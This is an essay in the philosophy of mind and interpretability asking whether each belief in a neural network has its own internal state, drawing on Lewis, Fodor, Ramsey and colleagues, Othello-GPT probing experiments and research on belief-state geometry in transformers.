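# One-to-one and one-to-many correspondence between computational states and propositional attitudes in neural networks

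## Beliefs, desires and the states of a neural network

A propositional attitude is a state, such as the belief that it is raining or the desire that it stop, that has a proposition as its object. People explain one another in terms of these attitudes, and lately they explain computer systems in the same way. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text) produces "Paris", and it seems natural to say that the model believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. But the model consists of a very large collection of numbers, and it is an open question how the belief corresponds to them. The belief might be one state within that collection, which the model could lose without any change to its other beliefs. Alternatively, a single large state might carry this belief along with thousands of others, as one map shows all the streets of a city.

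Meng and colleagues (2022) studied how the language model GPT-J produces "Paris" in the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) describes the experiment. The researchers fed in the sentence and recorded the model's internal values. They then corrupted the values for the words "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model stopped producing "Paris", and restored the original values at different layers to see where this brought the answer back. The last layer before the output mattered most, as expected, followed by certain values in a middle layer. The middle layer is therefore probably crucial to any belief the model has that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. But the experiment doesn't show whether the layer is specific to that belief. It might be just as crucial to the belief that the Colosseum is in Rome, in which case the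 experiment has found a place that many beliefs share.

### Propositions and attitudes

A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and it is either true or false. Chalmers starts from a standard view on which propositions have concepts as their parts, so that the proposition that the Golden Gate Bridge is large contains a concept of the bridge and a concept of being large. Other philosophers identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it holds. The choice between these views matters when asking whether each belief in a neural network has its own state, because it changes how many beliefs there are. For example, "2 + 2 = 4" and "3 + 3 = 6" both hold in every possible world, so they express the same proposition if propositions are sets of worlds. Someone who accepts both has one belief on this view, and two if propositions have concepts as parts.

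Every attitude has a content, which is the proposition, and a kind. Someone can believe that Australia will win the Ashes (a cricket series), want Australia to win, or suppose that it will in order to see what would follow. These are three kinds of attitude with the same content. Other kinds include intention, hope and fear. Credence, or degree of belief, is a numerical kind. A person with credence 0.25 that it will rain today gives rain a one in four chance.

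Chalmers gives two examples of why an interpreter needs to know both the content of a system's attitude and the kind of attitude it is. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, the list of active concepts is the same whether the content is to kill humans or not to kill them. Even an interpreter who knows the content, such as that Australians are unsuccessful, still needs to know whether the system believes it, gives it some probability, supposes it for the sake of argument, or has it as a goal.

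To count as an attitude, a state must have both a content and a type, such as belief or desire. A network might represent these separately, with one pattern for the content and a marker for whether that content is believed or desired. The same content pattern would then be used for both the belief that it is raining and the desire that it rain, so one state would correspond to two attitudes.

In practice, desires are harder to identify than beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that with an animal, one can rely on basic drives such as feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating. Researchers still dispute which drives language models have, if any. Most existing work deals with belief or knowledge, as do most of the examples here.

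Chalmers uses the term "generalized propositional attitudes" for a wider class of states that includes beliefs and desires but doesn't require a mind. A thermostat, for example, plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, and we can say so without crediting it with a mind. He uses the term to respond to the objection that networks have no beliefs because they have no minds. The question about correspondence still applies, since we can ask whether each item in a network's model of the world has its own state.

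Attitudes can also be occurrent, meaning active at a given moment, or dispositional, meaning that the holder keeps them while they are inactive. Chalmers believes that Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep, so that belief is dispositional. His active judgment that France has won more medals than Australia is occurrent. He suggests that in a neural network the activations, which change with each input, encode occurrent attitudes, and the weights, which are fixed by training, encode dispositional ones. This is a sensible first approximation, but some cases don't fit it. If a user mentions at the top of a long prompt that she lives in Lagos, the model may hold that fact in its stored activations for many pages without using it. The model then seems to have an inactive attitude that its weights do not encode, since none of them have changed.

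### Units, weights and directions

Philosophers first argued about neural networks as "connectionist models". *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) gives a description of them that still fits, much of it in the words of the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. A network consists of units, each with a numerical activation, and connections between units, each with a strength, or weight. Typically, one or more layers of hidden units lie between a layer of input units and a layer of output units. Each unit computes its activation from those of the units that feed into it, and many units also add a constant, the bias. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed while the network runs.

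If a hidden unit receives activations of 1 and 2 from two earlier units, over connections with weights 3 and −1, and has a bias of 1, its activation is 3 × 1 + (−1) × 2 + 1 = 2. (Real networks usually put the sum through another simple function, which makes no difference here.) A second unit in the same layer, with the same inputs but weights −1 and 1 and no bias, has an activation of −1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 1. Together, these values form the layer's activation vector for this input, (2, 1). Another input would give another vector, but the four weights would stay the same. Large models have much longer vectors. Chalmers puts the main stream of processing in Claude 3 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in 2024, at somewhere over 10,000 units for every token (a word or part of a word).

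Just as two numbers fix a point on a plane, 10,000 numbers fix a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. A direction is a line through that space, and a single number measures how far an activation vector reaches along it. For example, along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the vector (2, 1) reaches 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the vector (1, 0) reaches only 0.6. If texts about rain reliably give a high number along this direction and other texts give a low one, then the network encodes rain as a feature along it. A feature is any property of the input or of the processing that the network encodes. A network can encode more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions for them, which is called superposition.

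A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some fact from a network's activations. In the example, it could be the rule "rain, if the number exceeds 1". An intervention changes an internal state on purpose to see how the output changes. Adding the direction once to (1, 0) gives (1.6, 0.8) and brings the number to 1.6. If the model now starts to recommend umbrellas, the direction does more than correlate with rain. In a real case that Chalmers describes, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained a probe to tell from the activations whether square e4 held a black tile. When researchers alter the activations to match a white tile on that square, the network makes moves that suit a white tile.

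### Four patterns of correspondence

Correspondence is a relation between a set of the network's states and a set of attitudes. A state *carries* an attitude when the network has that attitude at least partly in virtue of being in that state. Excluding states that carry no attitude and attitudes that no state carries, the pattern of correspondence depends on how many attitudes each state carries and how many states carry each attitude.

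| Pattern | Attitudes per state | States per attitude | Smallest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | exactly one, always | exactly one, always | s₁ carries a, s₂ carries b |
| One-to-many | several, for at least one state | exactly one, always | s₁ carries a and b |
| Many-to-one | exactly one, always | several, for at least one attitude | s₁ and s₂ both carry a |
| Many-to-many | several, for at least one state | several, for at least one attitude | s₁ carries a and b, s₂ carries a |

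Ramsey and colleagues use the semantic network, an older type of memory model, as a clear case of one-to-one correspondence. Each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved, and a modeller can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing anything else.

They trained their own neural network, which had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, to classify sixteen propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and 5 biases. Many of the weights, biases and hidden units took part in the computation for each proposition, and each weight helped encode information about many propositions. The correspondence is therefore many-to-many if each weight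 is treated as a separate state S, but one-to-many if all the weights and biases together are treated as a single state, because that state encodes the network's judgments about all sixteen propositions.

Many-to-one correspondence appears mostly in comparisons between systems. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind* (1994), holds that a physical state has its content because of its causal role, which is roughly what causes the state and what the state causes. Different states may occupy the same role in different kinds of creature, and Lewis mentions space aliens and artificial intelligences as possible cases. He also warns against concluding too quickly that the states differ. Suppose two mechanical calculators are built to one plan. Each has two registers that can hold the carried amount during an addition, and a switch selects which one it uses. One machine carries seventeen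 in register A and the other in register B. On Lewis's account this is not a real difference, because in both machines the role belongs to a state of whichever register the switch selects. Someone who finds a fact about Paris in the ninth layer of one language model and in the fourteenth layer of another should first look for a similar description that fits both.

### The two views

The current dispute is between one-to-one and one-to-many correspondence. Lewis states both views in his essay in a way that is hard to improve on, although he attributes one of them to an opponent he calls Strawman.

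Strawman thinks that there is a language of thought, and that to have a belief is to have a sentence of that language "in the belief box", meaning that the sentence plays the causal role of a belief. Lewis compares this to a sheet of paper covered in writing. If one of the sentences is "Collingwood is east of Fitzroy" (two suburbs of Melbourne), it may be possible to tear out a snippet with exactly that content. Applied to neural networks, the view is that each belief has a state with only that content, whether a direction, a pattern of activation or a set of weights, which the network can gain, lose or use separately from the others.

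The one-to-one view is attractive because it lets beliefs serve as causal explanations. When people say that a model recommended a flight to Paris because it believes the Eiffel Tower is there, the belief, on this view, is a definite state that caused the recommendation. The view does not need a separate state for everything a network could be said to believe. Chalmers remarks that a system that believes p arguably also believes p-or-q, dispositionally, for every q. A finite set of sentences cannot include a separate one for each of these beliefs. A sensible defender will claim separate states only for the attitudes that a network stores or activates, and will treat the rest as consequences the network could draw.

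Now suppose that the sheet of paper is a map. Any piece that shows Collingwood to the east of Fitzroy also shows other things, such as a street along the border and something of the size and shape of the two suburbs, so no piece represents that one belief alone. In a hologram of the map, each fragment even keeps the whole arrangement in a blurred form, and Lewis puts connectionist networks in the same class. If minds work like this, he says, "beliefs" is a bogus plural, and people have beliefs "the way you have the blues, or the mumps, or the shivers".

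Lewis calls himself a robust realist about beliefs and desires. He is a realist about the whole system of them, which is an inner state that causes behaviour and may or may not divide into smaller pieces with contents of their own.

A defender of the one-to-one view could answer the map example by defining the belief that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy as the state of having some map or other on which this is so. Every belief would then have its own state by definition. Lewis allows this way of talking, but objects that such a state is a disjunction of endlessly many different maps and so cannot occupy a causal role. "Because he believes that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy" would only mean that he has a system of beliefs which causes what he does and on which, among much else, Collingwood is east of Fitzroy. This definition gives up the definite cause that made the one-to-one view attractive,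 so the version worth arguing about concerns states that can cause behaviour.

Ramsey and colleagues' small network behaves a little like a map. Its training set included the propositions that dogs have legs and that cats, like dogs, have fur, paws and fleas. It did not include "Cats have legs", but the network classed that proposition as true. A store of separate sentences would need a rule of inference to reach the same answer. However, this is a toy network, and one correct answer is weak evidence about larger systems.

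Lewis thinks the choice between the two views is an empirical question that grammar and common sense cannot settle. His remarks about shivering illustrate what an answer would look like. Suppose that one firing of a certain control neuron makes a person shiver for four seconds, and that in prolonged shivering the neuron fires every two seconds. Then it makes sense to call the shivering from each firing one shiver. The shivers overlap, so nobody could tell them apart by watching, but there really are several of them. The equivalent in a neural network would be separate causes inside what had looked like a single state.

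### Propositional interpretability

Propositional interpretability is Chalmers's term for interpreting a system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of propositional attitudes. The project has a precedent in the philosophy of the 1970s, when Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Donald Davidson set a similar problem but gave the interpreter only Karl's behaviour. For an artificial network, the interpreter starts with the computational facts, which are its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Chalmers adds the relevant facts about its environment, because on the most popular theories what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Researchers have very nearly all of the facts about a neural network, though nobody has ever had the full facts about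 a person. Chalmers hopes that these facts will one day support thought logging, a running record of a system's attitudes.

The project overlaps with mechanistic interpretability, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines as producing explanations of neural networks that are, among other things, causal and falsifiable. Much of that work identifies algorithms or concepts but not propositional attitudes. To attribute attitudes, an interpreter needs a principle for determining what a state represents, and Chalmers finds two in the philosophical literature. The first is based on information, so a state represents cats if it correlates with cats under the right conditions. The second is based on use, so a state represents cats if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at cats. Probes test for information and interventions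 test for use. According to Chalmers, few people now expect either principle to be enough alone, since information does poorly with abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often leaves the content indeterminate.

A system can represent something without believing it. Representationalists hold that having an attitude means having an internal state that meets certain conditions. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* sets out a version in which the state must carry information, be capable of causing things, have content that can be assessed as true or false, and play a certain role in the system's functioning. For belief, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025) proposes four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Because coherence is a relation between states, even a researcher who expects one state per belief will have to test many of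 them together.

Interpretationists such as Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has whatever attitudes best explain its behaviour, which does not require one inner state per attitude. A purely conversational model, however, provides little behaviour to interpret. A person who says one thing and does another gives an observer some evidence of what they really think. As *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out, a chat model's utterances are more or less its only actions, so when it asserts something and later contradicts it, there is no obvious reason to treat either assertion as its true belief. Chalmers suggests that in such cases the model makes different judgments at different times. If he is right, an interpreter should look for an occurrent state on each occasion, and may find no stable belief in the weights.

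## Which network states are counted, and three senses of one-to-many

In Ramsey and colleagues' small network, the pattern of correspondence depended on whether each weight or the whole set of weights counted as a state. The same choice arises with activations. An interpreter can treat a single neuron, a direction, a subspace (what several directions span, as two directions span a plane), a whole activation vector, a sequence of vectors or a weight matrix as a state. A network can, at the same moment, show a one-to-one pattern at one of these levels and a one-to-many pattern at another. So we can't answer whether each belief has its own state until we specify what counts as a state.

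The Othello experiment illustrates this well because there is little dispute about what there is to believe about the board. Each square is empty or holds a black or white disc.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can change many squares, and working out the state of the board from a list of moves takes some computation.

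Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) only on lists of Othello moves. It has eight layers and 512-unit activation vectors. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, since the four central squares start full. The researchers trained it only to predict the next move and gave it no information about boards, colours or rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% for a network trained without any of the games that began with one particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games.

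They then trained probes to tell from an activation vector whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which use one direction for each possible answer, got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the error of about 27% for an untrained network. A slightly more complex, nonlinear probe got 1.7% wrong at the seventh layer, while its error on an untrained network stayed above 25%.

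To find out whether the network uses this information, the researchers changed the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe decoded a board with one square altered. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. For 1,000 positions that can arise in play, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors (illegal moves included plus legal moves left out), against 2.68 without the intervention. For another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, and which were therefore unlike anything in the network's training, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

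Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network, but labelled each disc by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Colour had looked complicated because whether a black disc is "mine" depends on whose turn it is. Suppose the number along some direction is 1 when the disc on e4 is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours". A black disc then gives 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's turns, and a white disc does the reverse, so no cut-off along the direction separates black from white.

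The new labels also made interventions simpler. Adding the "mine" direction for a square to the activations was enough to flip its disc, and left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with 0.02 errors. The result also seems to hold beyond one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and found that they learned very similar board features.

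### The bag-of-heuristics objection

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from the summer of 2024, argues that the network probably works out the board by combining many independent rules of thumb, each concerned with a small part of it. People often describe these results by saying that the network has a "world model", which suggests a more general method. One of the rules is roughly that if someone plays on a4 while b4 and c4 are occupied, the network shifts b4, c4 and d4 towards "yours". The rule gives the wrong result if b4 or c4 is "mine", and later layers then have to correct it.

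The report also describes 610 neurons that fire almost exactly when the board contains any of several patterns that make the same move legal. Switching off such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of that move by an average of 1.5%. In the last layer, switching them off raised it by 15%, so those neurons seem to suppress moves. The researchers say they can't rule out a single compact algorithm working alongside the rules.

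I think this matters less for correspondence than it seems, because the objection is about how the network arrives at the board state. Someone can reach a belief through a hundred crude rules of thumb and still have the belief. The rule about a4 presupposes the states that the probes read, since it shifts the network's record of b4, c4 and d4.

One commenter on the report pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like a mass of unrelated local checks if it ran in parallel. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, describes rules that share one form, in which a certain number of "mine" discs in a given direction are followed by a "yours" disc. If most of the rules fit this template, the bag of heuristics looks more like a general method.

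Evidence that the network does not use its board state would be more damaging, and Nanda and colleagues found some. From about the middle of the game, the network often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board, perhaps because simpler shortcuts work when few squares are empty. But interventions on the board state still changed its predictions late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors, against 1.988 without them. The board state therefore contributes to the predictions, probably along with other factors.

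### What each unit carries

| Unit | What it carries in the Othello network |
|---|---|
| Neuron | In many cases, that some pattern on the board makes a particular move legal |
| Direction | The status of one square, such as whether the disc on e4 is mine |
| Subspace | The status of several squares, such as a whole row |
| Activation vector | The whole board after a given move |
| Sequence of vectors | The board after each move so far |
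| Weight matrix | Nothing about the present game, but part of what the network uses in every game |

The pattern is close to one-to-one if we count directions, at least for propositions about single squares, but one-to-many if we count activation vectors, because one vector carries a proposition about every square. These descriptions are compatible, so a defender of the one-to-one view who points to the directions and an opponent who points to the vectors may agree about everything in the network.

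Some units are still better than others. An interpreter could take half of one vector and three unrelated weights and call the result a state, but nothing in the network depends on that combination. The directions for squares pass a stricter test, because adding one of them changes the predicted moves in the way that changing that square should.

Whether the correspondence is one-to-one also depends on which propositions are chosen. The direction for "the disc on e4 is mine" corresponds to a black disc on one turn and a white disc on the next, so it matches one proposition about ownership and two about colour. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" and imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. Whether that neuron encodes distance in a complicated way or squared distance in a simple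 way depends on which quantity the interpreter finds natural.

### Joint encoding, shared components and rival readings

"One state, many beliefs" can mean three different things, and they have very different consequences.

In joint encoding, one large state carries many attitudes that an interpreter can still read separately. Suppose a network has two units, where the first is positive if the disc on e4 is mine and negative if it is yours, and the second does the same for f5. The vector (−1, −1) then carries the belief that the e4 disc is yours and the belief that the f5 disc is yours. Each belief is fully specific, and the network can change one without the other. For example, adding 3 to the second unit gives (−1, 2), which represents the f5 disc as mine and the e4 disc as still yours.

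Shared components, by contrast, threaten functional discreteness, because the network can't easily change one belief on its own. Suppose that the direction for f5 is (0.6, 0.8), so that it overlaps with the direction for e4, as happens in superposition. The vector (−1, −1) still represents both discs as yours, since it reaches −1 along the direction for e4 and −1.4 along the direction for f5. But adding the f5 direction three times now gives (0.8, 1.4), which makes f5 mine, as intended, but also makes e4 mine. An interpreter can still read both beliefs, but it is harder to tell which of them caused a given move.

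Changing how the real Othello network represents one square seems to have little effect on how it represents the others. Otherwise, its predictions would not have matched the legal moves on the altered board so closely.

Rival readings raise the more basic question of whether there is a fact about which attitude the state carries. The lists of moves don't include colours. If white moved first and the four starting discs swapped colours, every game would produce the same list. One interpreter could therefore read a state as "e4 is black" and another as "e4 is white", and both readings would fit the activations and the predictions equally well. The interpreters would have to look outside the network to settle the matter, for example at the rules of the games in its training data. Reading the state as "mine" or "yours" avoids this particular dispute.

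The kind of attitude can be uncertain, as well as its content. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* raises the possibility that language models accept propositions, treating them as good enough to act on, without believing them. Current probes would probably give the same result for acceptance and belief.

### Sentences and maps

Lewis's map combines joint encoding with shared components. A map of ten towns fixes the 45 distances between pairs of towns with only 20 coordinates, so moving one town changes up to nine distances at once. With a list of 45 sentences, one for each distance, someone could change a single distance without changing the other 44.

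However, the list could put A one kilometre from B, B one kilometre from C, and A five kilometres from C, which is impossible. A flat map drawn to scale can't show such distances. A system with map-like beliefs automatically has this sort of coherence, but it can't revise one distance in isolation. Its beliefs are still specific, since anyone with a ruler can read off the distance from A to B, but it has no separate state for each one.

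Chalmers is willing to count map-like states, such as a mouse's representation of the places around it, as generalized propositional attitudes. These states lack the structure of sentences, but what they represent about the world can be true or false.

The Othello network falls between the list and the map. Its beliefs about single squares behave like entries in a list, because an intervention can change one at a time. Its beliefs about legal moves, if it has any, behave more like distances on a map, because flipping one disc may make several moves legal or illegal together.

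### Points that carry a probability distribution

An ordinary map can't show uncertainty, but a network that predicts text often lacks the information to be certain. Its state might instead encode a credence for each of several possibilities. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on networks trained on data from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can do no better than keep a probability for each hidden state and update them all after each token. This list of probabilities is called a belief state, though a network that encodes one doesn't necessarily believe anything.

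Write the current belief state as a row of probabilities, η. For each token x, let T(x) be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, if it is in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The new belief state is

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. One of the processes in the experiment, Mess3, has three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. An observer who starts with a probability of one third for each state and then sees an A should move to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If a B follows, the result is about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

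Because the three probabilities add up to 1, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For Mess3, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. The researchers trained a small transformer, with vectors of 64 units, to predict the next token. They then fitted a matrix W and a constant vector c so that Wa + c was as close as possible to the correct belief state for each activation vector a. They found a plane in the final layer on which the activations reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the belief states so that each activation vector was paired with the wrong one, the fractal disappeared.

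This is joint encoding again, since each row of W (with its constant) works as a probe for one credence. But the credences also constrain one another, as distances on a map do. Because the probabilities of the hidden states must add up to 1, one can't rise without another falling. A separate state for each credence would allow the total to differ from 1, and it's hard to see why a good predictor would work that way.

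Another process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. For this process, no single layer contained an accurate linear representation of the belief states, but the activations of all layers together did, so an interpreter who counted only single-layer activations would have missed the representation.

The network's states can also be read in rival ways, because infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same data, and they may have different hidden states for the credences to be about. Shai and colleagues answer that each process has a minimal model, and that we should expect networks to represent belief states over that one. This is a reasonable way to choose, though it relies on a preference for the simplest description. They also note that they hadn't tested how the network updates its belief states. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric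 structures in transformer representations* (2025) takes up that question, and interprets attention (the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens) as building up the belief state by moving information within the triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

### Separate subspaces for separate parts of the world

A single joint distribution over several processes quickly becomes unmanageable as processes are added. Five independent processes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 possible combined states, so a joint distribution over them takes 242 dimensions. Keeping a separate distribution for each process takes only 5 × 2 = 10. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five such processes, with each observed token combining the outputs of all five. The trained networks' activations occupied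 about 10 dimensions, with each process in a subspace at right angles to the others, even when the network had enough dimensions for the full joint distribution.

So something like a one-to-one pattern returns at the level of subspaces. Each process has its own subspace, although one point within it carries several credences. This arrangement loses information when the parts of the world depend on one another. Suppose an observer knows that two coins landed the same way up, but not which way. Separate distributions give each coin a 0.5 probability of heads but don't record that the coins match. When separate distributions couldn't capture how the processes were related, the networks still began with separate subspaces and only gradually added dimensions to recover the missing information.

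The same arithmetic helps explain the Othello results. With three possibilities for each of 64 squares, a joint distribution over boards would need 3⁶⁴ − 1 dimensions, a 31-digit number. Separate distributions for each square need only 128 in total, which fit easily into a vector of 512 units. Separating them loses nothing here, because the moves determine the board and so leave no uncertainty about how the squares are related.

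### Belief states in language models

All of these networks learned from artificial data. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, came closer to ordinary language by having a language model write text while an intervention pushed its activations along one of eight directions. The directions were assigned places on a ring, and the active direction occasionally changed to one of its two neighbours. A small transformer trained on this text encoded the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the eight directions, but with a modest fit (R² = 0.49, where 1 is perfect). A control network trained on text in which the active direction could change to any other reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the fit did not depend on learning the ring structure.

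Jerpelea also distinguishes between the geometry of beliefs and the geometry of concepts. The average activations for the eight states lay partly on a ring, in the right order. This shows how the network arranges the eight possibilities, but it does not show how probable the network takes each of them to be. An interpreter who finds a neat shape in activation space could easily confuse the two geometries. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) faces a related problem. It identifies 13 groups of features that might encode belief states in Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, but treats them as preliminary evidence because features can span a triangle even if positions within it predict nothing.

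*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) provides the strongest evidence so far from full-size language models. Balcells, Lee and colleagues gave six open models prompts of 20,000 letters, generated by 40 hidden Markov models, without any further training. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. For two families of processes, the activations contained more information about the belief states than the next-letter probabilities could supply, so the models encode more than those probabilities there. Mess3 can't be used to test this, because its belief states and next-letter probabilities can each be computed linearly from the other.

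Balcells and colleagues also replaced the encoded belief state at the last ten letters with a different one. When they did this in the later layers, the models' predictions moved towards what the new belief state implied, while inserting an unrelated belief state had no such effect. The 2024 experiments involved no interventions. However, a belief state includes the information needed to predict the next letter, and that information alone could have caused the change. The researchers also altered the rest of the belief state and detected the change in later layers, but they did not show that it affects the models' predictions about letters beyond the next one.

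## The argument that each belief needs a state of its own

Researchers had to look inside the Othello network to learn that it has a separate direction for each square. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought we could know something like this in advance. He argued that a system with beliefs must have a separate inner state for each belief it stores or uses, because otherwise beliefs could not do what we ordinarily take them to do. He had humans in mind, but if the argument works, it applies to anything that has beliefs. A network without separate states would then have no beliefs, however sensibly it behaved.

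### Fodor's representational theory

Fodor's theory is a detailed version of the view that Lewis gives to Strawman. On this theory, to believe that p is to have an inner symbol that means p and plays the role of a belief. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (Egan 1995) gives the example of someone who believes that Clinton is a Democrat. This person stands in a certain computational relation to an inner sentence with that meaning. Roughly, perception and inference produce the sentences that stand in this relation, and reasoning and planning use them. If the same sentence played the role of a desire, the person would want Clinton to be a Democrat.

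The inner sentences belong to a language of thought, which need not resemble English. They have parts, and mental processes respond to how those parts are arranged. Suppose someone has the inner sentences "if there is snow in the mountains, the train will be late" and "there is snow in the mountains". A process that detects a pair of the form "if P then Q" and "P", and then adds "Q", will produce the belief that the train will be late. The process needs no understanding of snow or trains. Much of the theory's appeal is that it explains how a belief in a purely physical system can have effects that suit its meaning.

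In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn used the theory to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. People who can think one thought can generally think others with related contents, which is easy to explain if thoughts are sentences built from the same parts. Active units for John, loving and Mary don't by themselves show who loves whom. Von der Malsburg (2023) retells this example in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Critique of Connectionism*.

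In Fodor's theory, each belief has its own inner sentence, but different sentences can share symbols. The belief that Paris is large and the belief that Paris is in France have separate inner sentences, and both contain the symbol for Paris. So finding one component that is active in many beliefs doesn't by itself refute Fodor.

Fodor also argued from our success in predicting one another's behaviour. We do this rather well by ascribing beliefs and desires, and a natural explanation is that people have inner states that interact in roughly the way we suppose. For a long time nobody had a serious rival explanation. Neural networks weakened this argument, because they reproduced some intelligent behaviour without any obvious inner sentences. Fodor's case therefore depends more on an argument about causes.

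### Acting on one reason and not another

Ramsey and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who goes to her office. She wants to send some e-mails and believes she can do so there. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he will be there. Either reason would have been enough on its own, but she may have gone only to talk to the assistant, with the e-mails playing no part in her decision.

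The argument from causal explanation generalises from cases like this one:

1. A person can have two beliefs, each of which, with a suitable desire, would lead to the same act.
2. There is normally a fact about which of the two the person acted on.
3. If she acted on one and not the other, then the one was among the causes of the act and the other was not.
4. One belief can be a cause while another does nothing only if the two are separate states.

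If all four premises are true, beliefs are separate states, at least when someone could act on either of them.

The same thing happens with inference. Inspector Clouseau believes that the butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. He also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. He concludes that the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and we ordinarily assume that one of these answers is correct even if Clouseau can't say which.

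Some philosophers reject the third premise, holding that when we cite someone's beliefs we show that the act made sense and do not name a cause. Egan finds this hard to reconcile with how people talk. The word "because" seems to work the same way in "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health" as in "The fire started because the electrical system was overloaded". Alice's case is also a problem for this view. Both of her reasons make sense of the trip, so making sense can't be what distinguishes the reason she acted on.

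The last premise is harder to assess because "separate states" can mean states that can be active separately or states that have separate parts. Two tunes played on the same piano are separate only in the first sense. A pianist can play one without the other, and the audience can tell which one it heard. But the tunes share most of their keys, so nobody can remove the strings for one and leave the other intact.

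Common sense seems to treat beliefs as separate in both ways. According to Ramsey and colleagues, it makes perfect sense to say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys were in the refrigerator. Egan thinks this needs qualifying. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he presumably also stops believing that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. So beliefs come and go in small clusters, though not all together.

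### Sixteen propositions and one more

Ramsey and colleagues use the term propositional modularity for three conditions that they think common sense places on beliefs. First, beliefs must be functionally discrete, so that a person can gain, lose or act on one without the others. Second, they must be semantically interpretable, which means that a belief has its effects because of what it is about, and that phrases such as "believes that the train is late" are useful for stating general laws about people. Third, they must help to cause behaviour and other attitudes. Ramsey and colleagues argue that some neural networks contain nothing that meets these conditions.

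Their evidence is a pair of very small networks. Network A is their classifier, which learned to tell ten true propositions from six false ones. It receives each proposition as a string of sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the subject and eight for the rest, so "Dogs" is 11000011 and "have fur" is 00001111. The researchers trained it by backpropagation, which repeatedly adjusts every weight and bias to reduce the error in the output. They trained Network B the same way on the same list plus one more true proposition, "Fish have eggs".

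In a semantic network, the extra proposition would mean an extra node. Network B has no such part. It differs from Network A in many places, and none of the differences is the belief that fish have eggs. Both networks also classify "Dogs have fur" as true, but Ramsey and colleagues can find no shared feature of their units and weights that could be the belief that dogs have fur. Training on a slightly longer or shorter list would produce yet another set of weights. They conclude that, to someone who builds such networks, the believers that dogs have fur are "simply a chaotically disjunctive set".

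They conclude that there are no beliefs as common sense understands them if two conditions hold. The first is that the best account of human memory is a network with widely distributed storage, whose individual hidden units have no clear meaning. The second is that this network is a theory of memory itself, and not a description of the machinery on which a system of inner sentences runs. They don't claim that human memory is like this, and they point out that a reader who finds the conclusion absurd can instead reject such networks as models of the mind. That response is less useful for a language model, because a language model is a neural network. The open question is whether its states are as hard to separate as those of Network A.

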